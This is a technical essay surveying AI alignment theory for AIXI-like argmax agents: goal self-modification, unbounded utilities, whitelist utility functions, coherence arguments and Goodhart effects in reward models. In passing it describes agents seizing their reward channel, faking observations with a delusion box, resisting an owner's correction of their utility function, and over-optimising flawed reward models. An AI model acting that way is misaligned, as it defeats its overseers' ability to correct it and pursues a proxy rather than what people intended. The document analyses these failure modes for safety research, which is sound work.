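In Hibbard's design, the agent uses only the most probable model, so if that model contains no match for the goal's description, the goal refers to nothing. He says that the agent may then fail, or keep learning in case its model comes to contain a match. One of his toy goals refers to "the environment variable that is not observed", which works because the learned model has exactly one such variable. With two or none, the phrase would have no definite meaning.

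Mennen's agent keeps all the programs. Suppose $U$ gives a fixed default score to any program in which it finds no plant. Those programs add the same amount to every plan's score, so they don't affect which plan the device chooses. Its choice depends entirely on what happens in the remaining programs, however improbable they are. Some of those contain a plant, but others, which may be just as short, contain a structure that happens to match the description of a plant but isn't one.

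Richer percepts help somewhat. An agent with cameras and laboratory instruments would need a far more detailed model to predict what it sees, and the shortest such program might well simulate physics. But nobody can say in advance how that program would represent matter, and its parts would not be labelled. The diamond maximiser faces this difficulty when it has to find carbon atoms. $U(q, a_{1:m})$ avoids it formally, because a function of all programs already assigns a utility under every ontology that a computer can express, but somebody would still have to write that function.

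Hibbard is more hopeful. He distinguishes between worlds that the designers know completely, in part, or not at all. Chess is an example of the first kind, and a model-based goal is impossible in the last. The designers know the physical world in part, and he expects that they can describe a person by name, address, appearance and recordings in enough detail for the agent to find that person in its model. His example of a goal is "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". He assumes that algorithms exist for matching such descriptions to a learned model, but does not discuss how they would work. For an agent that compares every plan, the matching has to work even in worlds very unlike today's, including ones where John Smith's body or surroundings have changed drastically.

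Mennen's proposal has a further problem if the real world is too complex for any program in AIXI's prior to model exactly, for instance because it contains other agents as powerful as AIXI. AIXI could still predict its percepts very well by mixing many approximate programs, but $U$ would score only the approximations. The evidence favours programs that predict percepts accurately, and these could be badly wrong about unobserved things that affect $U$.

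### Whether the agent would rewrite its goal

All these designs assume that $U$ stays the same. A physical agent could edit its own code to replace $U$ with a goal that is always satisfied. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that a sufficiently intelligent agent would instead protect its goals, because its future self is more likely to achieve them if it still has them.

Everitt and colleagues work out when Omohundro's argument holds. In their model, each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the utility function it will have in the next cycle. (They also study agents that choose their next policy directly.) The agent can make any change at any time, which no real agent can do. If it still declines every change, a less capable agent that chooses in the same way should decline them too.

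One example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface and receives rewards between 0 and 1. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with the constant 1. Whether it types the command depends on how it evaluates the future. Suppose that good play earns an average reward of 0.6 per cycle, and that after the change the agent would earn 0.1 because it would no longer have any reason to play well.

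| How the agent scores future cycles | Keep the goal | Rewrite the goal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By whichever utility function it will have at that time | 0.6 | 1 | Rewrites |
| By its current function, assuming its later moves won't change | 0.6 | 0.6 | Could do either |
| By its current function, with its later moves predicted correctly | 0.6 | 0.1 | Keeps |

Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees how the change would affect its behaviour and judges the result by its current utility function, as in the last row. AIXI's formula assumes that AIXI will make every later choice by the same rule. If someone built AIXI into a world where it could edit itself, it would therefore seem to belong in the middle row, with no reason either to edit its goal or to avoid editing it.

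Hibbard had already proved that an agent of the careful kind has an optimal policy that never modifies itself. The agent's policy is already the best one by its current utility function, so no replacement can be strictly better by that function. He assumed that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, that the environment cannot read or write the agent's program, and that the agent modifies itself only for a strict improvement. The last assumption means that the agent keeps its policy when another is equally good. Everitt and colleagues prove that *all* optimal policies are essentially non-modifying, so their result also covers an agent that may pick any of its best policies.

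They assume that neither the agent's beliefs nor any of the utility functions depend on the modifications themselves. The percepts the agent expects therefore can't depend on what it has done to its own code. $U$ also doesn't need to penalise self-modification, which is an advantage because some changes are useful, such as a rewrite that makes the agent faster and leaves its behaviour much the same.

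An agent that maximises reward can keep that goal forever and still seize the reward channel, so keeping a goal does not make a bad goal safe. The reasoning also applies to changes that other people make. If the owner notices the plastic film and wants to correct the device's utility function, the device will predict that the correction would lower its score under its current function, so it will prefer a plan that prevents it.

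### Utilities without an upper bound

Some utility functions give AIXI no finite expected utility to maximise. For example, if the $n$-th world in an infinite list of possible worlds has probability $2^{-n}$ and utility $2^n$, each world adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite.

de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, proves that something similar happens to any agent with beliefs like AIXI's if its utility function is unbounded in a way that a program can verify. His agent gives every computable world a probability above zero, and some program can calculate a lower limit for each of those probabilities. Short programs can produce enormous numbers. Let $B(n)$ be the largest number that any of the first $n$ programs in a list outputs before stopping. $B$ exceeds every computable function infinitely often, including the function that says how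 large a utility must be to make up for a world's small probability. So there are infinitely many worlds whose utility, multiplied by their probability, is at least 1. The sum over worlds has no finite value, and the expected utility is either infinite or undefined.

This is true of every policy, so maximising expected utility cannot rank them. More evidence doesn't help, because whatever the agent has seen so far, some programs reproduce it exactly and then produce an outcome with a gigantic utility. If $U$ is unbounded in both directions, the expected utility is undefined.

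de Blanc's theorem covers functions of percepts, but Mennen sees the same danger for functions of world-programs, and assumes a bounded $U$ throughout. Quite ordinary goals are unbounded. The total amount of diamond in the history of the universe is one, since AIXI's prior includes programs for universes of every finite size. Capping the total would solve the mathematical problem, but it would also change the goal, because diamond beyond the cap would be worth nothing.

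Discounting is the usual way to bound total utility. If each cycle's utility is between 0 and 1 and the agent multiplies it by 0.9 for every cycle of delay, the total cannot exceed 10. All the cycles after the first 100 together add less than 0.0003 to that total.

### When a best policy exists

A bounded utility function may still have no best policy. In the first section's example, first watering on day $n$ gives utility $1 - 1/n$, which never exceeds 1. Mennen points out that an agent that chooses each action by the highest value it could still approach will put off watering every day and end with 0, when it could have had 0.99 by watering on day 100. One remedy is for the agent to pick, at the start, a policy whose value is within a tiny margin of the highest value it could approach, and then stick to it.

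Wyeth and Hutter require the utility function $U$ to be continuous. For any history and any margin, there must be a point after which nothing that happens can change the utility by more than that margin. Discounted sums satisfy this condition. Continuity is enough to guarantee that an optimal policy exists. Some sequence of policies has values that approach the upper limit, and because the agent has finitely many actions and percepts, a subsequence settles on a single action for each possible history. Those actions make up a policy, and continuity ensures that its value equals the limit. Continuity also implies that $U$ is bounded, so de Blanc's problem cannot arise.

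The continuity condition excludes some natural goals. "The plant never dies" is not continuous, because two histories can be identical for a million years and still get completely different scores. The theorem doesn't guarantee a best policy for such a goal, though one may still exist, since continuity is sufficient but not necessary.

### Programs that stop predicting

Even when a best policy exists, what AIXI does depends on how we choose to treat *semimeasure loss*, the amount by which the probabilities of the possible next percepts can fall short of 1. The loss arises because some programs output a few percepts and then compute for ever without producing another. No algorithm can identify all of these programs in advance, so AIXI's prior has to include them.

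Researchers usually interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, meaning that its interaction with the world ends. $U$ then needs a value for every history that stops. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They suggest treating it as the agent's total ignorance about how the history continues. In their version, the agent assumes the worst continuation that the history so far allows.

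Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.7 to continuing to a future worth 0.8, and the other 0.3 is missing. If the missing probability is read as death, and the designers gave death at this point a utility of 0.5, the plan is worth 0.56 + 0.15 = 0.71. Under the pessimistic reading, if the worst possible continuation has a utility of 0.1, the plan is worth 0.56 + 0.03 = 0.59. If a rival plan is worth 0.65 under both readings, the agent would reject it under the first and choose it under the second.

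The two readings agree for standard AIXI when rewards are never negative and can be 0, because the worst continuation then gives a reward of 0 for ever, and the standard formula assigns the same value to death. They differ when rewards are negative. If every reward lies between −1 and 0, death gives the highest possible score, and Wyeth and Hutter mention earlier work on the suicidal behaviour of such agents. Adding 1 to every reward would remove that incentive, although it would make no difference to an agent that is certain to go on for ever.

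The pessimistic reading has a computational advantage. If a program can approximate $U$ from below, a program can also approximate the best achievable value from below, which is not always possible under the death reading. But Wyeth and Hutter don't claim that ignorance justifies pessimism. They mention a third option, which goes back to Solomonoff, of leaving out the programs that have stopped predicting and scaling up the probabilities of the rest to sum to 1.

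## Utility functions that are safe by construction

If a utility function can depend on the agent's actions, designers can easily make one that is safe to argmax. They pick an acceptable policy and assign maximum utility only to following it. This has almost no practical use, but it shows that safe utility functions exist, for AIXI as well as for simpler agents.

### Full marks for one policy

Let $p$ be a deterministic policy, meaning one that always gives the same action after the same history, and let the agent live for $m$ cycles. Define

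$$U_p(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one } p \text{ prescribes at that point,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the agent follows $p$, its history has utility 1 whatever percepts it receives, so $p$ has an expected utility of 1 under any prior. No policy can do better, because $U_p$ never exceeds 1.

The plant's owner could choose "water whenever the probe reads dry" as $p$. The device may still have its robot arm and plastic film, but $p$ never prescribes pulling up the plant, so any history that contains that action scores 0.

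Dewey used the same function in 2011 to show that any agent can be described as a utility maximiser, and he called the construction trivial. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, give a version with a set $H$ of histories in which the agent behaves as its user intends. They argue that if $H$ has any members, some reward function makes such behaviour optimal. They take this as a reason to think that a learned reward function could in principle solve every problem of misspecified goals. $H$ needs to be chosen carefully, though. If it excluded every fortnight with hail, even those in which the device behaved well, the device would have a reason to keep evidence of hail out of its percepts.

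### Ties and worlds that stop

Every policy that maximises the utility function has to be acceptable, not only $p$. If a policy departs from $p$ after some history $h$ that $p$ could have reached, its expected utility is at most $1 - P(h)$, where $P(h)$ is the probability that the agent assigns to $h$ under $p$. The universal prior gives every finite sequence of percepts a positive probability, because some program prints exactly that sequence, so the expected utility of such a policy is less than 1. The policies that tie with $p$ differ from it only after actions $p$ would never take, so they behave exactly as $p$ does.

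With a narrower prior, the ties can be dangerous. If the device's prior assigns zero probability to a hot fortnight, a policy that stops watering in hot weather also has an expected utility of 1. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) calls two equally good actions an "argmax tie" and treats the choice between them as irrelevant. That is reasonable if only the agent's expected utility matters, but here the choice could kill the plant.

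This kind of reward also fails to single out a random policy. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves a similar result for environments in which the current state and the agent's action fix the probabilities of the next state. The reward is 0 for any action that $p$ might take and −1 for any other. This makes $p$ the only optimal policy if $p$ is deterministic, but if $p$ is random, every policy that takes only actions $p$ might take is also optimal. For example, a device that tossed a coin each morning and watered on heads might keep the plant alive, but never watering would score just as highly under this reward.

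An agent that only approximately maximises $U_p$ can sometimes depart from $p$. Its expected utility is the probability that it never departs, so an agent within 0.01 of the maximum may do anything in histories to which it assigns a combined probability of 1 per cent, and these might include the real one.

$p$ remains the best policy even when programs stop predicting, provided the designers give a score of 0 to a history that stops after a departure from $p$ and a score between 0 and 1 to one that stops before any departure. The pessimistic reading that Wyeth and Hutter propose meets this condition. It gives an unfinished history the score of its worst continuation, in which the agent departs from $p$ and scores 0.

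The scoring does need to be all or nothing. Suppose $U$ instead gave one point for each matching action over ten cycles, and $p$ began by flipping a switch with a one-in-two chance of ending the interaction. Following $p$ would be worth 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5 points. Leaving the switch alone and following $p$ from then on would be worth 9, if nothing else $p$ prescribes is dangerous.

For an agent that lives forever, $U_p$ is discontinuous, as is "the plant never dies", so Wyeth and Hutter's existence theorem doesn't cover it. $p$ is still a best policy if no probability is missing. A continuous substitute for $U_p$ gives $1 - 2^{-(n-1)}$ to a history that first departs from $p$ in cycle $n$, and 1 to a history that never does.

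### Functions that cannot read actions

The construction fails if $U$ depends only on observations. Suppose an agent is certain it has Ring and Orseau's delusion box, which can replace any observation with any other. For any such $U$, some sequence of observations scores highest. The agent can use the box to show itself that sequence while letting the plant die, and no policy scores higher. So if a dead plant is unacceptable, no function of observations alone is safe for this agent.

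Hutter's original AIXI has a related problem. Its designers could build a box that sends a reward of 1 whenever the agent's action matches $p$, but AIXI might then expect more reward from seizing the cable that carries it.

### The bubble-gum objection

The only hard part is choosing $p$. Anyone who can compute $U_p$ can also compute $p$, and could install $p$ directly without the search. For the balcony plant, $p$ is a one-line rule. But to write a utility function that makes AIXI run a hospital well, the designers would first have to work out how to run one well in every circumstance that might arise. One commenter called this kind of construction the "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function", after the marksman who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the hole.

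The function can exist without anyone knowing $p$. Suppose a disease has a cure whose description fits on the agent's screen, and doctors would test and use it. Then some policy displays the description, and there is a utility function that only this behaviour maximises. This is a Platonic utility function in the full sense, but somebody would already need to know the cure to write it down.

In 2022 a reader raised this objection with Turner, telling him that his case against argmax proved too much. The reader proposed a grader that gives 1 to the plan of sitting on a chair and chewing bubble gum in one extremely specific way, and 0 to every other plan. Argmax over all plans then produces harmless gum-chewing. Turner accepted the point and said that Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, had made a similar one some months earlier. He agreed that if the designers merely whitelist a few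 plans, the optimiser's curse can't hurt them, because the grading involves no judgement that a clever plan could exploit.

He then proposed a stricter test, which was to design an argmax agent that acts in the real world and does what people wanted, such as picking five flowers or making ten diamonds, by choosing a plan they could not have specified themselves. He guessed that nobody knows how to do this. He claimed that the whitelist no longer offers protection once a grader has to verify good outcomes that its designers couldn't have brought about.

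At least one narrow example satisfies the wording of this test. Suppose the agent acts only once, by printing a number, and $U$ is 1 if that number is the smaller of the two prime factors of a given 600-digit number. The designers may not know the factor, but a computer can easily check an answer, and exactly one action scores 1. Turner's flowers are harder because no calculation on the agent's action alone can establish that five flowers were picked. $U$ has to score the plan's effects through the agent's model of the world or its percepts, and a plan may be able to exploit either. The test therefore fairly describes what the whitelist leaves unsolved, but it is a conjecture about what people can design, and Turner does not prove it.

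### Any behaviour maximises something

In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah uses the same construction of a utility function from behaviour to dispute an inference from *coherence arguments*. These arguments hold that an agent that doesn't act like an expected utility maximiser is following a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy would never do worse and would sometimes do better. People had concluded from this that a superintelligent agent must be an expected utility maximiser and therefore dangerous.

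Shah answers that every policy maximises some utility function, namely one that gives 1 whenever the agent takes the action the policy prescribes. His version gives the 1 in each cycle, so it must assume that the interaction never stops. We therefore can't predict anything about what an agent will do just from the fact that it maximises some utility function. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates the point with a creature that just twitches, and notes that others made it before Shah.

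"AIXI with some utility function over histories" therefore covers every deterministic policy, including one that does nothing, so no theorem could show that all such agents are dangerous. An argument that they are dangerous needs a further premise about which utility functions people are likely to end up with.

Yudkowsky objects that Shah missed the original argument, which concerned agents that care about outcomes. An agent that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples will pay a penny for each swap, and after three swaps it has its original fruit back and is three pennies poorer. A utility function over histories can make this look rational by giving a high score to trading in circles, but Yudkowsky says that training that grades results would get rid of such an agent. Shah accepts that there are good reasons to expect goal-directed systems, but maintains that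 they come from how people build AI rather than from the coherence theorems.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument "technically sound" but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. AI Impacts also resists his conclusion. Neither disputes his construction, and the existence claim depends only on that.

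### Underrating good plans is harmless

A useful safe function would have to lie somewhere between a whitelist and a perfect statement of what people value. The definition leaves a lot of room there, because it restricts errors in one direction only. Suppose a best plan exists, and let $g$ be the acceptable plan with the highest score. Then $U$ is safe to argmax exactly when

$$EU(b) < EU(g) \quad \text{for every unacceptable plan } b.$$

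$U$ may even score every other acceptable plan at zero.

One way to meet the condition is to make $U$ pessimistic, so that no plan's score exceeds its intended value $V$. If at least one plan scores $c$ or more, the winning plan also scores at least $c$. Its intended value is at least as high as its score, so it is acceptable. The designers need a guarantee that $U$ never overrates a plan, even one that nobody has thought of, but they don't need to know how far it underrates any plan.

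The table gives two utility functions for the balcony plant, with intended values out of 100 and an acceptable level of 60. The numbers are invented.

| Plan | Intended value | Crude function | Detailed function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water when the probe reads dry | 90 | 50 | 65 |
| Water every other day | 70 | 0 | 64 |
| Water every third day | 65 | 0 | 58 |
| Water every day | 40 | 5 | 66 |
| Pull up the plant and cover the pot | 0 | 45 | 20 |

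The crude function is off by 51 points on average and ranks pulling up the plant second, but it is safe because the plan it ranks first has an intended value of 90. The detailed function is off by about 17 points on average and is more accurate for all five plans. However, it scores daily watering one point above watering when dry, so the device waters daily and rots the roots.

An accurate utility function still limits how bad the chosen plan can be. If no score is off by more than 26 points, as in the detailed function, the winner's intended value can be at most 52 below that of the best plan. If the acceptable level is 60 and the best plan is worth 90, every error must be at most 15 for this bound to guarantee an acceptable plan. That requirement is very hard to meet over all possible plans. The next section explains how search finds large errors.

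### Whether there is a correct ranking at all

The definition of safety gave each plan a single number, its intended value $V$. This assumes somebody could rank all outcomes from worst to best without contradicting themselves. Peter Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, doubts this for any decision that affects who will exist and how well they will live. He relies on theorems from population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes containing different people or different numbers of people.

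The simplest of them, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, rests on four conditions. The argument starts with a population whose members all have wonderful lives, at a welfare level of, say, 100.

1. Raise everyone to 101 and add a large group of people at level 1, whose lives are just worth living. By the first condition this is no worse, because everyone already there gains and the new lives are good ones.
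2. Replace this with an equally large population in which everyone is at level 2. By the second condition, which expresses a dislike of inequality, this is at least as good if the added group was large enough.
3. Raise everyone from 2 to 3. By the third condition this is better, because the population is still equal and everyone is better off.
4. Compare the result with the original population. By the fourth condition, some population with wonderful lives is at least as good as any population, however large, with lives barely worth living. Let the original population be that one.

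The first three steps make the last population better than the original, and the fourth makes the original at least as good as the last. Every complete and consistent ranking therefore violates at least one of the conditions.

Eckersley concludes that AI systems in high-stakes settings should not optimise a complete ranking of outcomes. In his view, learning the ranking from human feedback doesn't help, because a learned ranking must also violate one of the conditions. He would instead let a system treat some pairs of outcomes as incomparable, or give it probabilities over several rankings. The first option must leave at least two of the four comparisons open, because any three settle the fourth. Under the second, every ranking still violates at least one condition, so the four probabilities of violation add up to at least 100 per cent and the largest is at least 25 per cent.

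Dewey's agent puts probabilities on several utility functions and maximises the average, which brings back a single complete ranking. Eckersley's proposal therefore needs a different decision rule. One option he suggests is to act only when the action most likely to be best beats the next by some margin, and otherwise to ask for supervision.

His argument is a serious objection to trying to write down a correct $V$ for everything, but safety under argmax requires much less. The definition can be stated without $V$, using only a division of plans into acceptable and unacceptable. $U$ may then violate any of Arrhenius's conditions somewhere in its ranking, provided that the plans at the top are acceptable. For example, $U_p$ is safe even though it scores both paradise and catastrophe 0 if the agent reaches them by departing from $p$, which no ethical theory would endorse.

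How well this reply works depends on what "acceptable" means. If it means good enough, the original population above may well qualify, and so may many others. If it means that nothing better is available, then judgements that rank outcomes in a circle can leave no acceptable outcome. This problem doesn't arise for the plant's owner, but it does for designers who want an agent to bring about the best possible future. Such an agent would be choosing among populations like those in the theorem, and people may not even agree on which of them are good enough.

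Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended will try to disempower other agents in all or almost all cases. He allows an exception for objectives very finely tuned to preserve all other agents, but says it is unclear whether such tuning is definable or possible. A utility function that rewards following one harmless policy would preserve them, but it is not open-ended, so it doesn't answer his question.

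## What exhaustive search does to errors in a utility function

The detailed utility function for the balcony plant failed because it overrated one bad plan by just enough for it to win. An agent that compares every plan chooses the one with the highest sum of real merit and overrating. Whether overrating determines the choice depends on how many plans there are, how the errors vary from plan to plan, and whether bad plans tend to have large errors.

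### The optimiser's curse

Let $S$ be a plan's score (its expected utility), $V$ its intended value and $X$ the error in the score, so that

$$S = V + X.$$

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer’s Curse*, proved that people who always choose the highest-scoring option should expect disappointment, even if each score is correct on average. The proof takes two lines. Let $w$ be the winning plan and $b$ the plan that is really best. Then

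$$S(w) - V(w) \;\ge\; S(w) - V(b) \;\ge\; S(b) - V(b).$$

The first step holds because $b$ is at least as good as $w$, and the second because $w$ scored at least as high as $b$. The last quantity averages zero, since the scores are correct on average. The winner's overrating therefore averages zero or more, and the average is above zero whenever errors can make some other plan outscore $b$.

To estimate the effect, suppose $n$ plans are equally good and their errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. If $F(x)$ is the chance that one error is below $x$, then $F(x)^n$ is the chance that all $n$ errors, and therefore the largest, are below $x$. The average size of the largest error follows from this distribution.

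| Number of plans | Average overrating of the winner, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | about 2.0 |
| 1,000 | about 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | about 4.9 |

Overrating grows slowly. Going from a thousand plans to a million adds only about 1.6 standard deviations.

In this example the curse causes only false hope, because every plan is equally good. It does more harm when noise leads the agent to choose a worse plan. A commenter on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with ten boxes of coins. One holds 50 coins and is labelled correctly. The other nine hold 45 each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. In the commenter's draw, the highest label was 60, so anyone who trusted the labels would have taken 45 coins instead of 50.

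Real differences between the plans reduce the curse, though less than Smith and Winkler first thought. They simulated three options whose true values were one standard deviation apart and reported an average disappointment of 0.22. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raised the figure to 0.54 after a reader found a mistake in the simulation. The best of the three options is still chosen 73 per cent of the time.

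Exhaustive search overrates the plan it chooses by less when plans share the same errors. Suppose two equally good plans each have a score that is one point too high or one point too low, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one score is too high 75 per cent of the time, and the winner is overrated by half a point on average. If both scores always err in the same direction, the average overrating is zero.

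A policy's expected utility is an average over histories, so if the balcony device's beliefs are correct, no policy's error can exceed the largest error in the score of any single history. A fortnight has only 2<sup>28</sup> histories, and if the errors in their scores are independent and normal, the largest is about 5.9 standard deviations on average. If the errors of the device's 2<sup>32,766</sup> policies were independent of each other, the winning policy would instead be overrated by about 213 standard deviations. The number of policies is therefore not enough to show that exhaustive search is dangerous. Errors much larger than 5.9 standard deviations require a different distribution, or plans that themselves cause the errors.

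### Correcting the scores in advance

Smith and Winkler also proposed a remedy. The decision-maker starts with a prior probability distribution over the plans' true values, treats each score as a noisy measurement, and uses Bayes' rule to work out the expected true value given all the scores. The plan with the highest corrected value wins. If true values have mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, errors have variance $\sigma^2$, and both are normal and independent, the corrected value is

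$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(S - m).$$

Suppose plans are worth 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. A familiar plan scores 65, and scores for familiar plans have a standard error of 5. An unfamiliar plan scores 80 with a standard error of 20. The corrected values are 62 and 56, so the familiar plan wins. (If both had the same standard error, the correction would lower expectations but leave the order unchanged.)

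The correction works for any number of plans. A plan's corrected value is its expected value given all the scores, and those scores already determine which plan scored highest. So the corrected value of the highest-scoring plan is right on average if the prior and the variances are right.

The method needs probability distributions, and Ben-Haim (2019) asks in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, "where do you get these pdf's?" *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) makes the related point that the guarantee fails if the assumed prior differs from the true one. In the example, if the designers believe that the unfamiliar plan also has a standard error of 5, its corrected value becomes 74 and it wins, though such a plan is worth only 56 on average.

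Searching more plans makes this worse, because a plan can now score highest by belonging to a class whose errors the designers underestimated. Turner argues against relying on the correction because a search over a very wide space will find any large flaw in the prior or the variances. The corrected scores are usually better, but they make a utility function safe to argmax only if no bad plan has the highest corrected score.

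AIXI does not apply the correction by itself. It uses Bayes' rule to infer which world it is in, but it takes its utility function as given, with no probabilities for how far it departs from what people intended. Designers would have to build the correction into $U$, as Dewey did by giving an agent probabilities over several candidate utility functions.

### Light and heavy tails

*Goodhart's law* is the saying that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas asked when this becomes disastrous. They found that if error is independent of value, the answer depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

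An error distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of an error above $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential:

$$e^{ax}\,P(X > x) \to \infty \quad \text{for every } a > 0.$$

The normal distribution is light-tailed. Anything that falls off as a power of $x$ is heavy-tailed.

Suppose values and errors are whole numbers. One plan in $2^v$ has a value of $v$ or more, so each extra point of value halves the share of plans that reach it. An error of $x$ or more occurs in one plan in $2^{x^2}$ if errors are light-tailed, and in one plan in $(1+x)^3$ if they are heavy-tailed. The table shows how often a plan reaches a given score through value alone or through error alone.

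| Score | Through value | Through light-tailed error | Through heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 34 million | 1 in 216 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 10<sup>30</sup> | 1 in 1,331 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 in 10<sup>120</sup> | 1 in 9,261 |

With light-tailed errors, a score of 20 is good evidence of a value close to 20. With heavy-tailed errors, a score of 5 usually reflects real value, but among plans that score 20, the overrated ones outnumber the good ones by more than a hundred to one. So someone who tested the utility function on a few dozen plans would find that it worked well, but would learn nothing about how it behaves on the plans that an exhaustive search ranks highest.

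*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves both parts of this claim. It models selection as keeping only plans that score at least $t$, then lets $t$ grow. Both theorems require $X$ and $V$ to be independent and $V$ to have a finite mean.

For the heavy-tailed case they also assume that $X$ is *subexponential*, a slightly stronger condition, which means that when two independent errors have a large sum, almost always just one of them is large. The tail of $V$ must also be lighter than the tail of $X$ by more than a factor of $t$. Then

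$$\lim_{t\to\infty} E[V \mid V + X \ge t] = E[V].$$

In the limit, the selected plans are worth no more on average than plans picked at random. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*.

The proof splits the selected plans into four groups by value. One group has ordinary values and huge errors. In this group, a slightly higher value hardly changes the error needed for a high score, and the heavy tail of the error is so flat at that size that the probability hardly changes either. A high score therefore gives almost no information about value within this group. The other three groups are negligible. A plan with a very low value would need an even larger error, a plan with both value and error fairly high would need two rare things at once, and a plan with a huge value is rarer still because the tail of $V$ is lighter.

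For the light-tailed case, the assumption is that $P(X > t+1)/P(X > t)$ goes to zero, which is true of normal errors. If $V$ has no upper limit, then

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} E[V \mid V + X \ge t] = \infty.$$

Each further point of error is harder to find than the one before, so beyond some score an extra point is more likely to come from true value than from error. The optimiser's curse still applies, so the winning plan's score overstates its value, but harder selection keeps producing better plans.

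These theorems use "catastrophic" in a narrow sense. If random plans are harmless, as random twitches of the balcony device's arm mostly would be, then heavy-tailed errors under independence make the agent useless but no worse. The highest-scoring plan can be much worse than a random one only if large errors are especially common in bad plans, which independence rules out.

Value might also be heavy-tailed. If its tail matches that of the errors, a very high score comes from either extreme value or extreme error, with equal probability. The expected value of the top-scoring plan then keeps growing with its score, but the plan is poor about half the time. This would not satisfy anyone who needs every top-scoring plan to be acceptable.

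In *On Goodhart's Law, with an Application to Value Alignment* (2024), El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and Lê-Nguyên Hoang study how the correlation between a goal and its measure changes as the measure rises, and they reach a similar conclusion. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm, and prove that the tail of the discrepancy between the two quantities determines which form applies. The heavy-tailed column above shows how harm can arise even with independent errors, since selecting for a score of 5 mostly finds plans of above-average value, while selecting for 20 loses that gain.

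### Measuring the tails of real reward models

The main results in *Catastrophic Goodhart* concern *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a common method of training language models. Developers train a reward model to predict how people would rate a text, then train the language model to write texts that the reward model scores highly. To limit the damage from errors in the reward model, they subtract from the score a penalty proportional to the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the language model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model.

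Kwa and colleagues prove that if the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the original is arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the original but produces outputs with extreme rewards slightly more often. With the heavy-tailed distribution in the table above, about one output in a billion has a reward over 1,000. Raising that frequency to 1 per cent adds at least 10 to the average reward, with a divergence of about 0.15 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). Raising the frequency of rewards over a million to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. With the light-tailed distribution, the first change would produce a divergence of nearly 7,000 nats.

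If the heavy tail comes from errors and real value is light-tailed, the average value under these policies ends up no higher than under the original model. The theorem shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to produce other policies, with both reward and divergence growing.

They then looked for heavy tails in the scores from two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the fragments of text that language models process), and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked approximately normal, except that Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also ran an optimiser to search for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best sequence it found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33.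 Producing that sequence 1 per cent of the time would require a divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

This is fairly good evidence that ordinary sampling from those two models rarely runs into enormous errors, but it is much weaker evidence about an agent like AIXI, which would try every possible sequence. There are more than 10<sup>2000</sup> possible token sequences, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out extreme rewards among the ones they did not try.

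### When error depends on value

If real reward models have light tails, the theorems suggest that optimising against them should be safe. But Leo Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that optimising a reward model past a certain point made the outputs worse by the true standard. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and value are not independent in practice. They also suggest that a better search might reveal heavy tails in the open reward models, or that the models in Gao's experiments may have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

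The light-tailed result can fail even when the errors' dependence on value looks mild. In Kwa and colleagues' counterexample, a plan's value $V$ is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Plans with a value between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a variance of 4, and all other plans have no error. The errors average zero at every level of value, and nothing has a heavy tail. But only about one plan in a billion scores 6 by having a value of 6, while roughly one in a thousand reaches that score by having a value between −1 and 1 and a large error. However high the score, the winning plan almost certainly comes from this second group. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of its expected value as 0, but it should be 1, because plans with values near 1 need slightly smaller errors to reach a given score. The limit is still finite, whereas with independent errors it would have been infinite.

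Adrien Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped the independence assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's Law* (2025). They report that when goal and discrepancy are both light-tailed, dependence between them does not change the nature of the effect. If "effect" has the same meaning as in the theorems above, this cannot hold for every kind of dependence, because the counterexample has two light tails and still fails. They also construct a case with a light-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed discrepancy in which over-optimisation occurs.

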